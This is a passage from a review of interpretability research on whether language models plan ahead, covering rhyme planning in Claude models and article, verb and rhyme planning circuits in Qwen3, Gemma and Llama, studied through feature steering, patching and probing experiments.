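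The "rabbit" features seem to be the same ones that represent the word when the model reads it, not special planning features. The mention of carrots doesn't seem to be the only reason they are active at the line break, because "habit" is also active there and carrots don't suggest habits. Both candidates also get input from the rhyme features. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the rhyme features, the activity of both candidates fell to less than a tenth of its normal level. Some of that drop may follow automatically from the way one intervenes on cross-layer features, so the effects on the model's words are better evidence.

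### Changing the last word

The researchers measured those effects in two ways. In one, they kept the second line fixed up to "starving", changed features at the line break, and recorded how the model finished the line. In the other, they had the model write the whole second line again, and took 500 samples per experiment. The table lists the most likely endings.

| Change at the line break | Line fixed up to "starving" | Whole line rewritten |
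|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% | it 30%, gift 1% |
| Suppress both, inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4% |

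The tests with a fixed line are clearer evidence of forward planning because the features at the line break can't affect the ending by changing the words in between. Suppressing "rabbit" raised "habit" from 19% to 95%, even though "a starving habit" barely makes sense. Evidently, "habit" was already a candidate before "rabbit" was suppressed.

The model still makes part of its choice of the last word at the end of the line. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "it" rhyme with an "ee" rhyme, the most likely endings were "chimpanzee" (42%), "flea" (10%) and "monkey" (9%). The new rhyme came from the line break, but the phrase "like a starving" still made an animal likely. So the circuit combines planning with some of the improvisation the researchers had expected, and the line break seems to hold a rhyme and a few candidate words rather than just one.

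The first row of the table supports this reading. "Rabbit" ends only 22% of freely sampled lines, fewer than "habit" or "it", but 81% once the line contains "like a starving". "Rabbit" was a candidate from the start, but it became the most likely ending only as the model wrote the line.

### Moving the intervention

To find where the plan takes effect, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature at one token position at a time. They took the "green" feature from a separate poem, where it had played the same planning role. The probability that the line would end in "green" changed only when they intervened at the line break.

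The most informative result is that adding the feature at "starving" had no effect, even though the next token is the ending itself. If the feature simply pushed the model to say "green" wherever it was added, it should have worked at least as well there as six words earlier. This result makes the line break a planning site for the couplet, and it suggests that the model retrieves the planned word from the line break when processing later positions.

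This experiment covers one poem and depends on a hand-picked feature. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, objects that the original study does not report the steering strength, which matters because the best strength varied 25-fold across the open models and transcoders he tested. The objection is fair for the position experiment but not for the other interventions, whose figures list their strengths. Those strengths are high, since the researchers usually suppressed a feature by setting it to minus ten times its normal maximum.

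### Writing towards the word

Lindsey and colleagues made a separate graph for the word "like" to see whether the planned word also shaped the words before it. In this graph, the same "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features for comparisons that end in a noun, which are active before phrases such as "like a". According to the graph, "rabbit" was part of the reason the model wrote "like".

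They tested this by suppressing the "rabbit" features with the line fixed only up to "His hunger was". The model then wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". The two continuations differ from the first word, and each leads sensibly to its ending. In Hanna and Ameisen's later terms, one representation caused both the ending and a context that prepares for it. This is the study's best evidence for backward planning, although it is a single example.

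With the line fixed up to "starving", injecting "green" produced "green", "gremlin green" or "rat's green" in 41% of cases. In the last two, the model added a noun for the colour to attach to. Letting the model write the whole line gives broader evidence, with 73% of lines ending in "green" even though the injection was only a third as strong. One was "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green". The model evidently reaches the planned word more easily when it can choose the words that lead up to it.

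Another possible explanation for some of these lines is that injecting "green" makes green a theme of the line as well as its planned ending. Some lines that ended in other words still had green in the middle, such as "delighted by its orange-green sheen" and "debating whether it was green or red". A theme could lead the model to put related words before "green" without working backwards from the ending. This explains the "like" result less well, because "like" has no particular connection with rabbits.

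The strong interventions also had side effects. The study includes twelve sample lines from the two experiments that suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit". All twelve start in lower case, and nine start with "delighted", "debating" or another "de-" word. The unmodified model's sample lines start with a capital letter and have varied openings. The steered model was probably some way from its normal state, so the exact percentages are a poor measure of how strongly the features normally act. This disruption less easily explains why the lines still led to the injected word.

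### Twenty-five other poems

Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases (about 35 of 50 lines, if every poem received both words). Neither word rhymes with the first lines they published, and the model would rarely have chosen either without the injection, so the test is good evidence that a word injected at the line break can determine how the next line ends.

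It is weaker evidence for backward planning, because ending with a word is not the same as preparing for it. The published success cases vary a good deal:

| First line | Line after injecting "rabbit" | Line after injecting "green" |
|---|---|---|
| "The silver moon casts its gentle light," | "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." | "Upon the meadow's verdant green." |
| "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall," | "Soft and slow like a timid hare." | "And all the world is wet and green." |
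| "Boxes of books, a reader's delight," | "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit." | "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green." |
| "There once was a bot named Claude," | "Who loved to chat like a rabbit." | "who tried to be helpful and green." |

The description of pages that "hop and bounce" clearly prepares for "rabbit", since nothing about a box of books suggests hopping. The mention of a meadow prepares for "green" in much the same way. By contrast, "helpful and green" only attaches the word to a line that wasn't leading to it, and "chat like a rabbit" isn't much better. The 70% counts all of these endings alike, so it can't be read as a rate of backward planning.

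The line that ends in "hare" doesn't contain the injected word. This suggests that the feature represents the idea of a rabbit as well as the word, and that the model can choose a related word when it writes the ending. Since the researchers present this line as a success, their 70% may include some lines that end in a related word instead of the injected one.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, so it is unclear how often Haiku plans without intervention. They suggest that their transcoder may lack features for some planned words, in which case the method misses some plans, or that Haiku may not always plan and sometimes writes verse in other ways. The injection test can't distinguish between these explanations because it shows only that Haiku will use a word that researchers insert at the line break. Suppressing the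 model's own candidate words is more informative, but the published suppression results all come from the carrot couplet.

### Selection and reproduction

The couplet is also a selected example. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published cases as successes and existence proofs. The carrot couplet therefore establishes that Haiku can plan a rhyme this way, but not how common the mechanism is, even for rhymes.

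Haiku's weights and the transcoder trained on it are proprietary. As Jacopin points out, nobody outside Anthropic has checked the line-break result from beginning to end. Other groups have looked for the same mechanism in open models, with mixed results. Finding it in another model would not confirm the details for Haiku, and failing to find it could reflect a difference between the models.

Anthropic has since partly confirmed the finding itself. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to turn the description back into an activation. They edited the description of the activation at the line break in the carrot couplet, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then converted the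 edited description into an activation and replaced the original with it. Haiku consistently ended its line with "mouse".

This method uses no transcoder or attribution graph, which removes the worry that the planning site is an artefact of either. It is not fully independent of the earlier study, though, because the team, again at Anthropic, tested the same couplet at the layer where that study had located the plan.

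### Newer Claude models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mainly used the couplet to study Claude Opus 4.6, a larger and more recent model. The description of its activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, along with "habit". Such descriptions can contain false details, and this one quoted lines of verse that were not in the prompt, so the team tested it by steering. They edited the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, subtracted the original's from the edited one's, and added the difference at the line break.

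When the steering was strong enough, no lines ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines made no sense, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright, which had worked on Haiku, did not change Opus's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be lost in the conversion into words and back.

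The Opus result supports forward planning. It adds little evidence of backward planning, because the "ferocious mouse" line still begins "His hunger was like a". The edit also swapped carrots for cheese, so some of the effect may have come from the change of theme.

A clearer example of the middle of a line changing, as well as its last word, comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a method that finds, for each token in the vocabulary, a direction in the residual stream that on average makes the model more likely to say that token, now or later. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the direction for "fight" was prominent at the start of the second line, and Sonnet wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended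 with "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

"Coming" changed to "morning" before the model reached the rhyme, as backward planning predicts. But morning is closely associated with light, so a change of theme could explain this example more easily than it explains "like" in the carrot couplet. The example shows that a representation of the upcoming rhyme affected the word before it. Because the researchers made the exchange at every token position, it doesn't show whether Sonnet, like Haiku, keeps its plan at the line break.

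## Planning circuits in Qwen3 models of five sizes

Only Anthropic can trace circuits in its Claude models, and the best evidence of planning in them comes from one couplet. Hanna and Ameisen instead studied open models, using hundreds of prompts. They chose five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), these models have similar architectures and went through the same three stages of pretraining. Differences between them are therefore probably due mostly to size.

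Hanna and Ameisen had a per-layer transcoder for every MLP in the five models. The transcoders for the smallest model, which has 28 layers, have about 4.6 million features in total, and those for the largest, which has 40 layers, have about 6.6 million. Hanna and Ameisen also tested the outputs of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but did not trace it.

### Three tasks that need a one-word plan

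The main tasks are much easier than writing a couplet. In each one, the model has to write a function word and, right after it, the content word that determines its form.

| Task | Example prompt | Next token | Planned word | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | "Someone who handles financial records is" | an | accountant | 458 (353 "a", 105 "an") |
| is/are | "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" | is | 1 | 360 |
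| el/la (Spanish for "the") | "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" | el | pulpo (octopus) | 411 (223 "el", 188 "la") |

The a/an prompts describe 108 professions and 350 concrete nouns. Claude wrote the descriptions, and the researchers rewrote or removed the poor ones. A program generated the is/are prompts by subtracting numbers between 1 and 9. Each a/an and el/la prompt starts with a completed example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist," because without one the models tended not to continue with an article.

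A model that always wrote "a" would be right on 77% of the a/an prompts, so Hanna and Ameisen measured recall for each article separately. Recall for "an" is the fraction of prompts needing "an" on which the model predicts it. Recall for "a" was above 0.8 in every model, but the 0.6B and 1.7B models never predicted "an". Recall for "an" rose through the 4B and 8B models and passed 0.8 at 14B.

Models succeeded on the is/are task at a smaller size. On prompts that needed "is", the two smallest models mostly failed, the 4B model scored just below chance, and the 8B and larger models answered every prompt correctly.

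Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the small models failed because they couldn't produce the word "accountant" or subtract. They supplied the article or verb themselves and looked at what came next. After the right article, models above 4B gave the expected noun more than 80% of the time, and smaller ones did moderately well. After the right verb, every model gave the right number. The small models gave the right number even after the wrong verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". So they could work out the number but didn't use it one word earlier to choose the verb.

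The 14B and 32B models reacted differently to a wrong verb. After a wrong "is", they tended to write "1" regardless of the correct answer, so the sentence was grammatical but the arithmetic was wrong.

### From "accountant" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen computed a circuit for every prompt and inspected a sample by hand. In the 14B model's circuit for the accountant prompt, features for accountants and accounting are active at "is", the last token of the prompt. They activate features that promote tokens beginning with "acc". These activate features for saying "a" or "an", which raise the score of "an".

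As in Haiku, the planning features seem to represent the word whether or not the model is planning to write it. The is/are circuits have a similar structure, in which features for "1" activate features that promote "is". Features for "2" and "3" also appeared fairly often, but those for higher numbers were rarer. Hanna and Ameisen could not tell whether the models lack such features or the transcoders miss them.

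Testing the circuits on all prompts required an automatic way to pick out planning features. A program selected a feature if it was active at the last token of the prompt and met one of two conditions: its decoder vector promotes the planned word or its beginning, or the word appears in five of the ten texts that most activate the feature. The program's selections were similar to those made by hand.

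This rule depends on the researchers' guess about which word the model will choose. If a model planned to write "bookkeeper", it would correctly choose "a", but the test would count this as an error and the program would miss the plan. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that the models do not always plan the intended word.

Hanna and Ameisen also calculated how much of the prompt's total influence on the output passes through the planning features. On "an" prompts, this share was larger when the model chose the right article than when it chose the wrong one. On "a" prompts, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. The share was never large, and they think much of the rest passes through features that detect that an article must come next and promote "a" and "an" equally.

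### Removing and boosting the plan

For the main causal test, Hanna and Ameisen set the planning features to zero on prompts that a model had answered correctly, and multiplied them by five on prompts it had answered incorrectly. Zeroing the features lowered the probability of the correct article, and boosting them raised it greatly, with a slightly larger increase in the larger models. But both effects appeared almost entirely on "an" prompts.

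A likely reason is that models default to "a", which is much more common than "an" in English. Without its planning features, a model writes "a", which is wrong before "accountant" but right before "therapist". Features for "therapist" can therefore be active in advance without affecting the article. Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, this means a model can plan "an accountant" without planning "a therapist", because the planned word causes the choice of article only in the first case.

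The test's design could exaggerate its results, because almost any disturbance is likely to make a model worse when it is right and may make it better when it is wrong. Hanna and Ameisen therefore repeated both interventions on the same number of randomly chosen features that were active at the same token. Zeroing random features occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them by five did not help, so the boosting result is more convincing than the zeroing result.

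These interventions measured only the effect on the article, which is the backward half of planning. The main evidence that the features also lead to the planned word comes from a separate experiment. Hanna and Ameisen boosted the same kind of features while the models continued fragments from TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, and the models often went on to write the corresponding word.

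### Two simpler explanations

The "accountant" features might raise the score of "an" directly, because their decoder vectors happen to point towards it. Together with a general tendency to write an article, this would be enough to produce "an accountant". The effect would still be causal, but closer to word association than to working back from a goal.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while freezing all the other features at their original values, so that only the direct effect on the output remained. Zeroing the planning features then did less harm, and boosting them lowered the probability of the right article about as often as it raised it. Most of the benefit of boosting therefore depends on features between the planning features and the output, such as those for saying "an". The TinyStories experiment supports this, since the models seldom wrote "a" or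 "an" before the planned word. It also suggests that the planning features only affect the article when the context already calls for one.

Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single word spanning several tokens. Writing "an" would then involve no more planning than writing the first syllable of "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen reply that the is/are task gives similar results, and that a model is unlikely to store "is 1 dog left" as a unit. On prompts that needed "is", zeroing the planning features generally lowered the probability of "is", and boosting them raised it.

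This is a good answer to the single-word explanation, but the is/are task is also ambiguous. A feature for "1" could represent the number of dogs left in the story rather than a token the model plans to write. The model needs that number to choose "is", even if it hasn't yet planned how to continue. Hanna and Ameisen's definition allows for planned concepts as well as planned tokens, so the result may count as planning either way. The accountant case is clearer because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound of the next word, not its meaning.

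### Spanish and Chinese

Results were much weaker on the Spanish task. Recall for "la" improved with model size but never exceeded 0.6, and even "el" was not always right. Interventions on planning features had little effect, mainly because few such features were active. These mostly responded to the English word for the planned noun, which is odd because English nouns have no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen3 is not very capable in languages other than English and Chinese.

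They also tested Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". The right measure word depends on the noun, so a model has to anticipate the noun to choose it. They wrote ten sentences that each called for a different measure word, and found that features for the noun, such as "bird" or "painting", were active before it appeared. When they replaced one sentence's planning features with another's, the measure word changed to match the new noun in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models.

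The direct effect was more important here. With the other features frozen, the swap still worked about half as often. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that the noun's features promote them directly. So the explanation they rejected for "an" may be partly right for Chinese, but ten sentences are too few to show how much it explains.

### Incomplete circuits in the 4B and 8B models

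Boosting the planning features also made the 4B and 8B models much better at choosing "an". This suggests that these models already have links from a planned word to its article, but that the planning features are often too weak or too few to activate them.

Hanna and Ameisen checked this by counting the active planning features on "an" prompts. The 0.6B and 1.7B models had very few. The 4B and 8B models had many when they answered correctly and notably fewer when they didn't. The 14B model had many in both cases, though slightly fewer when it was wrong. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the mid-sized models fail at least partly because they activate too few planning features. They did not separately measure whether the links to the article features are also weaker.

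A later study makes it less likely that faulty transcoders explain the absence of planning features in the smallest models. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the same Qwen3 transcoders to study how models manage a store of facts about a user. In the 0.6B model, they found features that affect whether the model adds, updates or deletes a stored fact. Zeroing ten of these features changed the probability of the model's choice by 0.26 more than zeroing random features did. So the 0.6B transcoders can reveal causally important features, at least for some tasks. For extracting the facts to be stored, Mao and colleagues found no detectable circuit at 0.6B and a strong one at 4B, which is close to the size at which planning features become common.

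Depth may matter more than the number of parameters. The 0.6B and 1.7B models both have 28 layers, the 4B and 8B models have 36, and the 14B model has 40. The planning results for "an" fall into roughly the same three groups. A chain from "accountant" to "acc" to "an" needs several layers in sequence, so more depth could plausibly help. However, five models from one family are too few to separate the effect of depth from that of total size.

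### How Qwen3 finds a rhyme

For a test closer to the carrot couplet, Hanna and Ameisen used Qwen3 32B to produce 985 first lines on 43 topics, such as first love and the weather. Each model then wrote a second line, choosing the most likely token at each step, and a program used a pronouncing dictionary to check whether the lines rhymed. After "Whispers of wind through the emerald trees," the 0.6B model wrote "The moonlight dances on the water's edge," and the 4B model wrote "Singing the hush of a summer breeze."

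The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. Also counting rhymes that match only in the vowel, such as "craze" with "page", raises its rate to about 80%. The 8B model's rate by this looser count was more than 70%.

The researchers then traced the last word of up to 100 successful couplets per model. In the larger models, the same circuit appeared repeatedly, for example in the 14B model's couplet "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model shows little sign of planning when it starts the second line. Roughly halfway through, features activate that normally respond a few tokens before the end of a line of poetry. These cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line, where "end of line" features mark the right place. The heads copy features for the sound "-ayed" into the second line, and these eventually lead to "laid". End-of-line features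 then make the model finish the line.

The graphs cannot show why the heads attend to earlier positions, so Hanna and Ameisen investigated this with interventions on couplets that the models had rhymed correctly. The table gives results for the models larger than 0.6B.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply end-of-line features by 5 early in the second line | The line ends early |
| Multiply them by −5 after the rhyme | The model keeps writing and does not end the line |
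| Multiply them by −5 at the end of the first line | Fewer than 20% of lines rhyme |
| Multiply near-end-of-line features by 5 early in the second line | A rhyme appears more than two tokens early |
| Multiply them by −5 throughout the second line | Fewer than 20% of lines rhyme |

The boosted models sometimes rhymed several times in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Reversing the features left the text fluent, so the loss of rhyme wasn't just general damage to the models.

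To test the attention heads, Hanna and Ameisen picked the five in each model whose attention to the first line dropped most when they suppressed the near-end-of-line features. They redirected that attention to the start of the prompt. Rhyming fell far below its original 100% but stayed 20 to 30 percentage points higher than when they reversed the near-end-of-line features. These heads therefore carry an important part of the rhyme information, though probably not all of it.

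This circuit is closer to improvisation than Haiku's, which has candidate words ready at the line break. Qwen3 stores only the sound of the rhyme, at the end of the first line, and retrieves it late in the second. Google's Gemma 2 9B has a similar late lookup. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in it that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affect the output only near the end of the second line. Jacopin, using different transcoders, also found no sign of a rhyme plan at the line break in Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B.

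### Forward planning without much backward planning

A stored rhyme could still be a plan if the model used it to shape the second line, so Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the rhyme features at the end of the first line meet their two conditions for planning.

Finding these features automatically was difficult because Qwen3 represents a rhyme such as "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. The researchers looked at the ten tokens that activated each feature most, and selected the feature if all ten were shorter than five characters, no single word accounted for more than five, and at least seven started with the same vowel or ended with the same consonant. Most of the selected features were relevant to rhyme, but the rule missed a fair number of other rhyme features.

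Hanna and Ameisen then multiplied a couplet's own rhyme features by −3 at the end of its first line, and added another couplet's rhyme features at seven times their original strength. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, or up to 60% if vowel-only rhymes count. This is good evidence of forward planning. They compare the 40% with the 60% of couplets that the 14B model rhymes without steering, which makes the steering look more reliable than it was, because they steered only couplets that the models had already rhymed.

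Steering also changed the words in the middle of the line. In the 8B and 14B models, the steered line diverged from the original sooner than a randomly sampled line did. In the 0.6B and 1.7B models, steering changed the line no more than random sampling did.

These changes are evidence of backward planning only if they prepare for the new rhyme. Suppose a first line ends in "stayed" and the researchers steer the model towards rhymes with "night". They remove the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, then have the model complete each while still steering towards "night". If the model chose the earlier words of the steered line to lead to the new rhyme, it should be more likely to finish that line with a word like "light" than to finish the original line with one.

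The models reached the new rhyme about equally often from the steered line and the original line. When Hanna and Ameisen turned the steering off, the steered line still led to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The original line did so almost 100% of the time, but this comparison is misleading because they had selected lines that ended in the original rhyme.

Steering changed the middle of the line but did not make the new rhyme fit better, so the effect does not amount to backward planning. The 8B and 14B models did slightly better than the smaller ones, so they may do some weak backward planning.

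The test may also be too insensitive to detect some backward planning. It targets a whole family of rhymes, and many lines can end naturally in "night", "light", "sight" or "bright", so a model needs little preparation to reach one of them. A plan to end with "rabbit" constrains the line much more. The result rules out strong preparation for a rhyme sound more clearly than it rules out occasional preparation for a particular word.

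### Features that plan a short phrase

In a few of the 14B model's couplet circuits, features for a particular word were active before the model wrote it. In one couplet ending in "in the night", a feature that promotes "night" was active before the phrase was complete. Hanna and Ameisen thought the model might use such features to plan a short phrase, even though it did not seem to plan the whole line.

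They tested this outside poetry, where the model has no rhyme to work towards. For each model, they took the ten words with the most features of this kind. They gave the model openings of 5 to 15 tokens from TinyStories and set the features to three, five or seven times their original values. They then checked whether the model wrote the word, whether the text was coherent up to that point, and whether the words before it had changed to suit it. Claude judged coherence and agreed with the researchers on 80% of 100 examples. The researchers judged the changes in wording by hand.

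One story originally continued "She saw a cat and started to follow it". Boosting the "night" features changed this to "She saw a cat in the night". Boosting the "dream" features often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream". The larger models more often wrote the target word and adapted the words before it. But only about 10% of the 14B model's outputs passed all three checks, and the results depended heavily on the steering strength.

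"Recurring" is stronger evidence of planning than "in the", because it prepares for "dream" quite specifically, while "in the" could precede thousands of nouns. Both could also come from the model's tendency to complete familiar phrases, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the features may work by promoting common word sequences that end in the target word. That would meet their definition of planning over a short distance. But they haven't shown that these features have the same effect at their normal strength, and the features appear in only a small minority of couplets.

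### Why larger models might plan more

Hanna and Ameisen offer several hypotheses about why planning grows with model size, but tested none of them directly. One is that backward planning is hard to learn. A model has to represent the planned word and also learn what that word requires of the text before it, which differs from task to task. For example, the circuits for articles and couplets have little in common. A model with limited capacity may first learn simpler ways to improve its predictions, then learn to plan only on tasks common enough to make planning worthwhile. This would explain why Qwen3 14B plans its articles but not its couplets.

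Another hypothesis concerns teacher forcing, the standard way of training a language model. The model predicts each token of an existing text from the correct earlier tokens, even if it predicted some of them wrongly. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) showed how this can prevent a model from learning to look ahead. Its experiments used graphs in which several separate paths lead out from a central node. The model received a shuffled list of the connections and had to write the path from the centre to a given goal.

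Only the first step requires looking ahead, because after that each node has only one next node. During training, the models were always given the correct earlier nodes, so they could predict the later ones by looking up the next connection. They learned this shortcut and chose the first step at random, so with five paths they were correct about a fifth of the time. The same architectures learned the task when Bachmann and Nagarajan trained them to write the path backwards from the goal, which shows that they could represent a solution.

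Something similar may happen with "an accountant". If a model wrongly predicts "a" during training, it still receives "an" from the text, and "accountant" is then easy to predict, so the mistake affects only one prediction. But teacher forcing doesn't completely remove the incentive to prepare for later tokens, as Wu and colleagues showed with their sine task.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that on-policy reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward for text it writes itself, may put more pressure on models to plan. If the model writes "a" too early, it has to continue from there, so planning badly can reduce its reward.

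The Qwen3 results are not a proper test of this idea, because the Qwen Team did not put these five models through the full reinforcement learning it used for its largest ones. It trained them to imitate larger Qwen3 models, first on text those models had written and then on the small models' own text. In the second phase, a small model has to continue from its own mistakes, but it learns to match the larger model's predictions and receives no reward for the finished text.

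Hanna and Ameisen also compared the models with their base versions, which have had only pretraining. From 1.7B upwards, the base versions were slightly better at predicting "an", so pretraining alone seems to be enough for this kind of planning. On the is/are task, the base versions were much worse at predicting "is", although they could do the subtraction. Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the training data, since the later training concentrates on mathematics, while the a/an sentences look more like ordinary pretraining text.

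## Where open models store a coming rhyme

Haiku prepares its rhyme at the line break, whereas Qwen3 looks it up late in the second line. Three research projects in 2026 tested where other open models store the rhyme by changing a model's activations at one token position at a time and checking whether the second line ended differently. Many of these experiments don't need a transcoder, so they cover far more models than circuit tracing has.

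The studies' conclusions seem to conflict largely because the studies did not all change the same token. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal and report it in models with as few as one billion parameters. Ma and Rui tested 14 models and found only one that uses a rhyme stored at the line break. Jacopin found that changes at the line break had no effect on the rhyme in four small models.

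### The last word and the line break

Suppose a couplet begins "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", and a researcher changes the activations at "brick" to resemble those of a word that rhymes with "rain". If the second line now ends in "rain", the model may have selected that rhyme early and written the line to lead to it. It may also have improvised, generating most of the line without using the rhyme and then attending to the altered sound at "brick" near the end. In that case, the intervention would have worked much like editing the prompt.

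The line break is a more informative place to intervene. It has no sound of its own, so information about the rhyme can only get there if attention heads copy it from earlier words. If intervening there changes the ending, the model must have copied the information and used it. This still doesn't fully prove planning, because a late lookup could read the copy instead of the original word, but it does rule out the possibility that the researcher only altered the word that the model looks up.

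### Steering 23 models

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "night", and had Claude write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 of these lines to calculate steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. To steer from family A to family B, they averaged the residual stream at one position and layer over the 85 lines of each family and took the difference:

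$$s_{A \to B} = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_A).$$

They added this vector at the same position while the model read a new test line from family A, then sampled the second line 50 times for each test line. They tried the vector at the last word and at the line break, in different layers, and kept the combination of position and layer that worked best for each model and pair of families.

Steering at the last word worked in every model, usually in the lower layers. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhyme. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhyme poorly even without steering.

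Steering at the line break had a strong effect in only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In both, it was somewhat less effective than steering at the last word. Maar and colleagues suggest that some information passes from the last word to the second line without going through the line break.

They tested this in Gemma 3 27B by preventing later tokens from attending to the last word, the line break or both. The model could no longer rhyme well when both were blocked, but it still could when only one was, so either position holds enough information for a rhyme.

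Two sparse autoencoder features are consistent with this pattern. One feature in Gemma 2 9B is active on words that rhyme with "night" and at the line break after a first line with that rhyme, but not at the line break after the second line, where no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the rhyming words but shows no special activity at the line break.

The two Gemma models seem to store mostly the sound of the coming rhyme at the line break. Maar and colleagues tried to steer them there towards a specific word, either "night" or "light", which rhyme with each other. This changed the target word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, less than steering between rhyme families did. The experiment used only one test line, but it suggests a difference from Haiku, which represents particular words such as "rabbit" at the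 line break.

### Patching the line break

Ma and Rui studied Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, Gemma 3 from 1 to 27 billion, and Llama 3 from 1 to 70 billion. They first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word, and tested them on another 200. If a model prepares the rhyme at the line break, a probe should do better there than at the first token of the second line. In Gemma 3, this advantage grew from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B. In Qwen3 and Llama 3 models up to 8B, it was indistinguishable from zero, but it was clear in the largest models.

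To find out whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui patched activations between pairs of prompts that differ in one word. In one pair, the first prompt has the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the other has "fear" instead of "fright". They ran the "fright" prompt with one activation from the "fear" prompt and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". In one successful case, the model's second line was "and hoped that someone would appear." The words in each pair have similar meanings, so a change of theme is unlikely to explain the new rhyme.

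The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they replaced the activations at one position in every layer at once.

| Model | Last word | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Patching the line break changes the rhyme only in Gemma 3 27B. In single-layer patches, the last word controls the rhyme in the early layers, and the line break has little effect. Around layer 30 of 62, the influence shifts from the last word to the line break. The line break's effect peaks at layer 33, where 63% of the lines switched rhyme. This is consistent with the model copying the rhyme from the word to the line break at about that depth, because changing the word in a later layer would be too late to affect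 the copy.

Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B showed no such handover. Probes could decode the rhyme at the line break, but patching that position had almost no effect at any layer. These models seem to hold a copy of the rhyme there that doesn't affect how they finish the line.

These results come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 sampled lines for each. At layer 33 of Gemma 3 27B, the rate ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for the average is 48% to 78%. The strength of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the gap between this model and the others is much larger than that uncertainty. Ma and Rui repeated the comparison with steering vectors, using ten rhyme families and 100 training lines for each. In Gemma 3 27B, steering at the line break in layers 30 to 40 produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, steering again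 had no measurable effect.

The prompts also included the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the models couldn't use the rhyme to choose how the line began. The experiment shows where the rhyme comes from, but gives little evidence of whether it affects the rest of the line.

### A corrected replication

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the Haiku result in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using openly available cross-layer transcoders. One prompt was a four-line poem whose third line ends in "about" and whose last line breaks off after "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and injected a feature for "around", one token position at a time.

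The probability of "around" stayed near 5 in 100 million at every position except the last token of the prompt, where it jumped to 46%. In Llama, a similar intervention raised the word "that" to 78%. The model has to write the rhyme immediately after the last prompt token, so a feature that promotes "around" can have its effect there without any plan. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, presented this single sharp peak as a replication of Haiku's planning site.

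Jacopin added a correction in July 2026, stating that the effective position in these two models is the last prompt token, and that the line break, which is the effective position in Haiku, has no causal effect in them. The replication therefore reproduces the finding of a single effective position, but not its location.

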